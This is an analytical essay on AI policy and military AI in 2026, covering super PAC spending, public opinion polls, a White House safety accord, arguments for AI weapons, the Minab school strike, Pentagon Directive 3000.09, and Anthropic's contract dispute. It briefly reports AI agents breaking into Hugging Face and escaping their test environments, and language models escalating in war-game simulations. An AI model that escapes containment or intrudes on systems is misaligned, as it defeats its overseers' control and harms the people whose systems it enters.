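Leading the Future does not accept that it failed. It says its effort will last several elections, and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It still had just over $20 million after the vote. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in October that it wanted to support politicians who would work on a strong and responsible national framework for AI. Sam Altman, whose company's president had been one of the super PAC's largest donors, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim thinks the super PAC misjudged the future, because it backed removing state laws without a federal replacement just before a series of incidents made that position unpopular.

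### What the public wants

Polls had shown the difficulty well before those incidents. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities. Four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. This is close to the choice that Andreessen presents, though people answering a survey don't face the consequences of the delay they approve.

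Pew Research Center used different wording and got a similar result. In August 2024 it asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% said not far enough, and 21% said too far. Pew also asked AI experts, and 56% of them said not far enough, so ignorance of the technology can't explain the public's view.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, but still ranked only 29th of 39. In an NBC exit poll that November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Blue Rose compared AI with other issues, whereas people asked directly whether a subject matters can say yes to every subject. Neither poll shows that people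 vote on the issue. The public clearly prefers more regulation to less, but nobody has shown that this preference decided many races.

### The White House changes course, partly

The administration's tone had begun to change in the spring, after Anthropic announced its hacking model Mythos. By the end of June, Techdirt was describing Trump as "shutting down AI" and mocking the investors who had expected him to protect it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still released new frontier models that autumn, but investors could no longer assume that the White House would leave developers alone.

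On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House and signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies are no longer supposed to acknowledge the older term. The change imposes no duties on companies, but it is likely to cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for something that may never exist and federal documents will now use almost the same word for AI in general, including spam filters.

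OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk also signed a one-page safety accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The signers promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, which summarises a Reuters report.

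The accord's form suits techno-optimists very well. It has no penalties or timetable, and the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Its content suits them less, because a promise to stop AI tools from breaking into other people's systems makes sense only if the tools might do so without anyone intending it, which Andreessen had dismissed as a category error. The accord also falls short of Horowitz's 2024 position that regulation should follow once things started happening that needed it. Two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the government asked for promises instead of regulating.

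Brockman signed the voluntary accord for OpenAI. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance criticised industry leaders who support safety in public while funding candidates who oppose regulation. OpenAI answered that the Brockmans' donations were personal. Signing a voluntary accord does not strictly contradict opposing binding rules, but the promise is worth less when the person making it has also spent money to prevent it from becoming mandatory.

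In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, including religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes it as having no budget or legal authority. Its leaders are the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, and Kupor, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

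Ferguson's double role is awkward because his commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. But the commission is applying existing law after something went wrong, which is how Andreessen said governments should deal with AI, so techno-optimists have less reason to object than it might seem.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force moved further from the programme. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Michael to set up a way for companies to report incidents. The administration had begun by repealing Biden's reporting requirement and was now trying to build its own reporting system, though the Force cannot make companies use it.

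## The case for building AI weapons

Andreessen's firm invests in makers of autonomous military systems, but he wrote very little about such systems in 2023. People at Palantir and Anduril, two companies that sell to armed forces, have made the case more fully. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of the AI that armies use today instead searches images and intelligence reports for possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Supporters make much the same arguments for both, but most of the evidence from recent wars concerns the targeting software.

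### Andreessen on war

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that military strength comes from technological strength, and that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. He quotes and agrees with an atomic energy commissioner who said in 1953 that nuclear weapons had been the main American shield "against the barbarians". His only claim about AI in war in the manifesto is that it could prevent deaths from friendly fire. Drezner notes that Andreessen gives international relations a single paragraph.

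In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen predicted that AI would reduce wartime death rates "dramatically". He argued that leaders make terrible decisions in war because they are under pressure and short of information, and that AI advisers would help them avoid errors and "unnecessary bloodshed". Alan Jacobs replied in the margin of his copy that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that advanced AI would help them do it. The prediction could hold only for an army that tries to spare civilians and sometimes kills them by mistake. Even that army may find it easier to start a war that risks fewer of its own soldiers, so deaths per battle could fall while the number of battles rose.

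### A book and 22 points

Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, make a much longer case in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley "has lost its way" by building photo-sharing apps and advertising platforms, and that it should go back to building what the state needs. In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X as *The Technological Republic, in brief*. The post had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (2026).

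Many of Palantir's points have nothing to do with weapons. The company also suggests moving away from an all-volunteer army and describes some cultures as "regressive and harmful", a description that drew the most scrutiny. DW's *Palantir* (2026) quotes the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, who wrote, "If Evil could tweet, this is what it would!" The political scientist Cas Mudde called the text "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to stop doing business with the company. Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, recalls thinking a year earlier that the whole book should have been a tweet. In these remarks, Varoufakis and Mudde object to the company's politics in general and don't address its case for AI weapons.

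Palmer Luckey makes a similar case in more practical terms. He founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, sold it to Facebook, and in 2017 co-founded Anduril, which makes drones, autonomous aircraft and the software that coordinates them.

Palantir and Anduril both profit if governments accept the argument. Governments supplied 55% of Palantir's $2.87 billion in revenue in 2024, according to its annual report. Its revenue grew to about $4.5 billion in 2025, and a little over half still came from governments. Anduril gets nearly all of its revenue from governments.

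Between them, Karp, Zamiska and Luckey make four separate arguments:

- Engineers owe their country help with its defence.
- Other countries will build AI weapons anyway.
- AI weapons will deter war.
- AI weapons are more precise than the alternatives, so fewer civilians die.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. A weapon might deter an enemy, for example, without being at all precise.

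### What engineers owe their country

Karp and Zamiska base the duty on history. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made the first personal computers possible, also built equipment for CIA spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in what is now Silicon Valley. The Air Force supported the research behind a famous 1960 paper on how people and computers might think together. They conclude that the engineers who benefited from this history have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defence.

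Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) summarises proponents' complaint that the engineers most capable of building military software are also the most reluctant to do it. The American Conservative sympathises, and says the most successful states have had elites "with skin in the game".

The history is mostly sound, but it supports a broader duty than the one Karp and Zamiska draw from it. They cite a letter that President Franklin Roosevelt sent in November 1944 to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Roosevelt wanted wartime research methods to serve public health and national welfare in peacetime. By that standard, an engineer could repay the debt by working on vaccines. A writer for Common Dreams accepts Karp's call for a common purpose but says that purpose shouldn't be to build "killing machines" more efficiently.

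Palantir's comparison of military software with a rifle is harder to dismiss. If a Marine asks for a better rifle, the company writes, "we should build it; and the same goes for software". A country can debate whether to fight a war and still equip the people it sends. Google dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analyses drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018, but the project continued because Palantir took it on.

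But loyalty to the Marine includes telling him when the rifle doesn't work. Early M16 rifles often jammed in Vietnam, partly because the Army had changed the gunpowder. In 1967 a congressional inquiry severely criticised how the Army had managed the programme. An engineer who warns that a targeting system is unreliable is likewise helping the soldiers who will use it.

### The state and the market

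Karp's belief in a duty to the state differs sharply from Andreessen's belief in free markets. Andreessen lists "statism" among his enemies and ends the manifesto by declaring it is time to build. Karp and Zamiska complain that the founders' rallying cry "was simply to build", and that few founders asked what to build or why. They think governments have left too much to private companies, because the market "often fails to deliver what is most needed at the right time". They also criticise the belief that technology will solve all of humanity's problems, which is close to Andreessen's claim that it can solve every material problem.

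The two sides differ most over what talented people should do. Andreessen's "ultimate moral defense" of markets is that they draw people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions" into peaceful work. Karp and Zamiska want engineers to leave such work and equip an army. The Libertarian Institute's *A Palantir Manifesto* calls Karp and Zamiska's programme "the very opposite of a free society", citing compulsory service among other things.

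The positions are closer in practice. Andreessen accepts that markets generate the wealth to pay for national defence, and his firm owns part of Anduril, so he can profit from government contracts even if he dislikes the state.

### If others will build them anyway

Palantir argues that AI weapons will be built, because adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates", and that the question is who will build them and for what purpose. Much of this is true. Russia and China are both developing such weapons, and a country without them could lose to one that has them.

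However, the term "AI weapons" covers very different machines. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea has to fire within seconds and is rarely aimed near civilians. A drone searching a city for particular men may have hours to wait for a human decision, and it flies among civilians the whole time. A military can build the gun without building the drone. It can also choose how long a weapon may search, over what area, and who can call it off. Luckey has said that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch, so he already accepts one limit. Governments can also agree to ban a weapon that several countries already know how to make, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

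Ukraine is a good test of the argument because it is fighting for survival against an enemy that doesn't pause. The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still leave the final decision to strike to a person because they consider the risk to civilians too high. They may change their minds as the software improves. But if a country under invasion can keep this limit, the enemy's behaviour doesn't force anyone to drop it. A government that fears falling behind may drop it anyway, as the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict.

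### Would AI weapons deter war?

Palantir says that the atomic age is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." is about to begin. It also says American power has prevented military conflict between great powers for almost a century. That overstates the record, since the Second World War ended in 1945 and American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea a few years later. Many historians attribute much of the peace since then to nuclear weapons. Those weapons still exist, so AI weapons would add to atomic deterrence rather than replace it.

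In a 2025 TED talk, Luckey argued that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons could keep China from invading Taiwan, and warned that the United States would otherwise run out of munitions within days. A 2023 report by the think tank CSIS partly supports this warning, finding that American forces would probably use up some of their long-range precision missiles in less than a week.

The reasoning can be put in one line. A government has something to gain from attacking when

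*pV* > *C*,

where *p* is its chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to it and *C* is the cost of the war. Suppose success is worth 100 and the war costs 40. With a 60% chance of success, attacking is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If the defender's drones cut that chance to 30%, attacking is worth −10, and the government is better off staying at home.

Drones deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them and believes they work. Everybody could see the result of a nuclear test, but a country that demonstrates its software also helps the enemy find ways to defeat it. Reports of failures may also lead an enemy to doubt that the drones work. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had failed during a US Navy exercise, and that Ukrainian forces had stopped using one of the company's attack drones because it kept crashing.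 Anduril replied, correctly, that failures are a normal part of development.

Weapons that react in seconds could also start a war that nobody wanted. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. If two rivals each had a system that answered attacks automatically and had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance that at least one would fire by mistake over 20 years would be about 33%. If people reviewed every alarm and caught 90% of the false ones, that chance would fall to about 4%.

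Review takes time, though, and a government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike will want to allow less time for it. Karp and Zamiska open their book with a line from the strategist Thomas Schelling, "The power to hurt is bargaining power." In 1960, Schelling also warned that two countries might go to war only because each feared the other was about to strike.

The evidence that AI would make this worse comes from war games. In one that RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run simulated countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) lists this tendency and invented answers among the weaknesses of language models in war. The games don't show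 how likely such escalation is in a real crisis, where governments have much more to lose and can make these decisions themselves.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Luckey often compares AI weapons with land mines, and asks what is moral about a mine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank. He is right that a weapon that can recognise a bus and hold its fire is better than one that explodes under anything. But the comparison doesn't show that such a weapon is better than a soldier, or that its targets are the right ones.

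The published figures on accuracy come from three very different systems:

- **Ukrainian drones.** Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so companies have added software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar studied these drones for CSIS in 2025.
- **Maven.** The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes, finds objects in satellite and drone images and combines them with other intelligence. Livingstone cites Pentagon data on it that Bloomberg published in 2024.
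- **Lavender.** In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Israel's army used a program called Lavender to mark men in Gaza as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

| System | Reported accuracy | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
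| Ukrainian drones with AI guidance | 70–80%, against 10–20% without it | How often a drone hits the target its pilot chose |
| Maven | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts; below 30% in bad conditions | How often the system correctly identifies an object |
| Lavender (alleged) | About 90% | The share of marked people who had links to a militant group |

The Ukrainian figures are the best evidence for the precision of AI weapons. A pilot who needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine misses less often. But a drone can hit its chosen target even if the target was chosen badly. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets are camouflaged.

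In 2024 Maven was less accurate than people, though it has probably improved since. Its main advantage was speed. That year, researchers at Georgetown University reported that an American unit of about 20 people using Maven could do as much work as some 2,000 people did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Even a much more accurate system can flag more false targets than real ones when real targets are rare. Suppose a town has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, and the software recognises 90% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military. It will flag 90 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones.

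Sources told +972 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza. If a tenth of them had no link to a militant group, that is about 3,700 people. The sources also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male, and that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army disputes this account too, and says analysts examine each target independently.

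The increase in speed is better documented. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that another AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. Commanders, not software, decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. If they allow 20 for each militant, an accurate bomb will still kill many people.

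### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab while children were in class. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children.

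President Trump blamed Iran for the attack. But ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to have Tomahawks. In March an American military inquiry preliminarily found that the United States was responsible. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said that, based on these findings, the attack broke the laws of war and was more than "a blameless mistake".

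As far as anyone has shown, the missile hit the building its planners had targeted. They believed it was part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, but it had become a school years earlier. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the site several times without correcting the entry. Commanders could also have ordered an optional check on the intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did.

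Reports conflict on AI's role in the Iran school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. He adds that AI would probably have avoided the error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) calls AI's role unclear but describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

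In early July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press investigation that found there was still no final official account of the Iran school strike. Later that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were asking for one.

Both accounts attribute the mistake to old information, so a more accurate missile would only have hit the school more reliably. Minab is partly an argument for more AI, because software that searched public maps could have caught the mistake. But software that relied on the old database would have repeated it, and could have done so at hundreds of sites in a day.

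### How much time people have to check

The White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes on targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven, which at first included Anthropic's model Claude, combined the intelligence, ranked the targets, and suggested which unit should attack and with which weapon. Maven proposed roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

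Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says the war has added to long-standing concerns about AI-assisted targeting. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations. Officials have not published how long reviewers in the Iran war spent on each target, so her concern is unconfirmed.

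Fast targeting can still include careful checks. Spending an hour on each of 340 targets a day would take about 43 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, a small number for an armed force of more than a million. AI could even make such checks easier by freeing analysts from searching through images.

The Pentagon instead cut the staff who work to reduce civilian harm. Starting in 2022, the Biden administration hired about 166 people for this work, and Crootof writes that the Trump administration eliminated their positions. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team at Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, went from ten people to one. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant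 to speed up the work.

This is a poor way to get precision, and it may not help to win wars either, because a missile that hits a school has missed the enemy. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Special operations missions there succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

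The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it is wrong to fight with weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they did not choose this attack. The commander sent it out but couldn't predict what it would do. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that if none of them deserves the blame, armies shouldn't use such a weapon.

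One answer is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians is to blame for releasing it, much as an owner is to blame for letting a dangerous dog loose in a park. This works when the danger was obvious, but less well when the weapon passed its tests and then failed in a way nobody expected.

Human mistakes already leave a similar gap. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them had meant to hit a hospital. Marta Bo writes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that whether such errors can be war crimes is central to debates about the law of targeting.

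Crootof thinks people should face criminal punishment only for wilful acts, but she says this leaves a loophole for accidents. She proposes ways to compensate victims and hold governments to account even when nobody committed a crime. That would meet much of Sparrow's concern, whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Crootof also points out that American military contractors are protected from product liability, so a company can earn money from a targeting system without paying for the harm its defects cause.

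### Dignity, and Arkin's reply

Some ethicists would object even to a machine that made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a decision to take a life should belong to a person, who knows what death is and can choose to show mercy. In his view, a machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets treats them as data, which violates their dignity even if the law would have allowed a soldier to kill the same people.

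The usual reply is that war already offers little dignity. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider each person under the shell, and a soldier who kills in a rage shows his victim no respect. Defenders of Heyns can answer that a person still decided to fire that shell at that place. The main disagreement is over what to do if machines would kill fewer innocent people. If human soldiers would kill 100 bystanders in some campaign and machines only 50, someone who rejects the machines for the sake of dignity has to justify the 50 extra deaths.

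The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes machines could achieve such a reduction. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, and feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin is right to compare robots with soldiers as they actually behave.

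He proposed a component called an ethical governor, which would check each attack before a weapon could carry it out. It would block any attack that the laws of war or the army's own orders forbid. If an attack passed, the governor would compare the expected harm to civilians with the military value of the target, look for a way to do less harm, and block the attack if the harm was still too great.

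These checks depend on accurate information. A governor that relied on the old database would have approved the strike on Minab. Recognising people is also harder than Arkin's rules imply. Crootof describes a Pentagon test in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect them. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system missed them all. An enemy could learn such tricks quickly, and software that makes these errors may also mistake civilians for soldiers.

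In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof calls this a case of automation bias, because the ship's computer displayed the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew believed it despite contrary data. That explanation is a reason to trust machines less. Arkin uses the same disaster to show how people under stress see what they expect to see, which is a reason to trust people less. Both explanations are plausible.

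Arkin has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers can show that the weapons comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers do. No army has yet published a test that shows this.

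## Who sets the limits on AI weapons

Somebody would have to impose a moratorium like the one Arkin supported and decide when to lift it. Armed forces could do that through their own rules, suppliers through their terms of sale, or governments through a treaty. The American military already has a rule, though it is looser than many people assume. In 2026 one supplier insisted on stricter limits, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with that supplier. That November, governments agreed to start drafting international rules.

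### The Pentagon's directive

The American rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal order first issued in 2012 by the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target.

A weapon counts as autonomous if it picks its own targets once someone has activated it, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may search for candidates, rank them, choose the moment to fire and steer the missile. The operator can also select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

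Maven, which proposed targets in Iran for officers to approve, is at most semi-autonomous by these definitions. The directive's strictest procedures therefore don't apply to the kind of AI that armies use most.

Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the department does not define "appropriate". American officials defend this by saying that no single level suits every weapon, and a gun that shoots down missiles does need less supervision than a drone over a city. But without a definition, it is hard for anyone outside the department to show that a weapon breaks the rule. A commander who sends a weapon into an area and lets it pick its own targets might already be exercising enough judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest revision a missed opportunity to clarify the term.

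Autonomous weapons also go through a senior review:

1. The military service that wants the weapon checks whether it is exempt. The main exemptions are for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, and for non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials examine the design. They check that it leaves room for human judgment, accounts for the risk to bystanders, and keeps each attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If the weapon can't keep to those limits, it must stop or ask an operator. Lawyers make a preliminary review.
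3. The service tests the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
4. Before anyone uses it in operations, three senior officials examine the test results, the training and the controls, and lawyers complete their review.
5. If the software, the targets or the setting later change substantially, the process starts again.

This is a sensible procedure, especially because officials review each weapon again after it's tested. But it doesn't ban any type of weapon, and all the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, though not the standard of human judgment. The directive also doesn't cover the CIA, the police or border control, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes.

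The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* kept the standard of human judgment from the 2012 version. It added the department's principles for ethical AI, a working group to support the reviewers, and an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The revision appears to be still in force. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

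### A strategy for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that could waive requirements not found in statute. The board could therefore waive Directive 3000.09, although nobody has reported that it did.

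The strategy's reasoning is close to Andreessen's. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He may be right about software that sorts supply orders, but an imperfectly aligned weapon could attack the wrong people. The directive's tests are meant to find such faults before the weapon is used in a war.

In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct American forces, as Central Command does in the war with Iran. Each service will set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines for the work, with the aim of starting operations by 1 October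 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The new command, like any other, would have to obey the directive and use autonomous weapons only in ways the reviewers have approved. It would also be a large organisation with a permanent interest in getting more uses approved.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Most of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge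 Rita Lin set out the emails and meetings.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do".

Amodei's argument about surveillance was different, because there the technology might work too well. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Reading millions of these records used to take more staff than any agency had, and AI removes that obstacle. He thought the law had not caught up with AI, and that a promise to obey it would therefore not protect people.

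Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created with hostile saboteurs in mind, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

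Amodei refused. On the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

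There is little evidence that Anthropic had a veto. Its restrictions existed only in its contracts. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would need to call the company for permission to make an exception. If so, he had reason to worry, because officials might have needed to make that call during a missile attack. But the call would only have been a way to loosen two restrictions, and it gave Anthropic no say over anything else. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

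### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had acted under two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin saw no evidence for this either.

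The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology in wartime.

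At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Rao is right that nobody can fully inspect a large model, but in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. That difficulty therefore can't explain why only Anthropic got the label.

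The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, but under Lin's ruling it can't forbid them to do other business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

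### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published some of the wording. Google's terms are known only from an April report in The Information.

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | What settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Anthropic's own terms |
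| OpenAI | Its models may not direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance | Law and policy as they stood at signing |
| Google (reported) | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for mass surveillance without such oversight | The government, with no veto for Google |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which its contract cites. Since the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review, the contract probably allows them too. But the contract at least fixes the policy as it stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting the directive.

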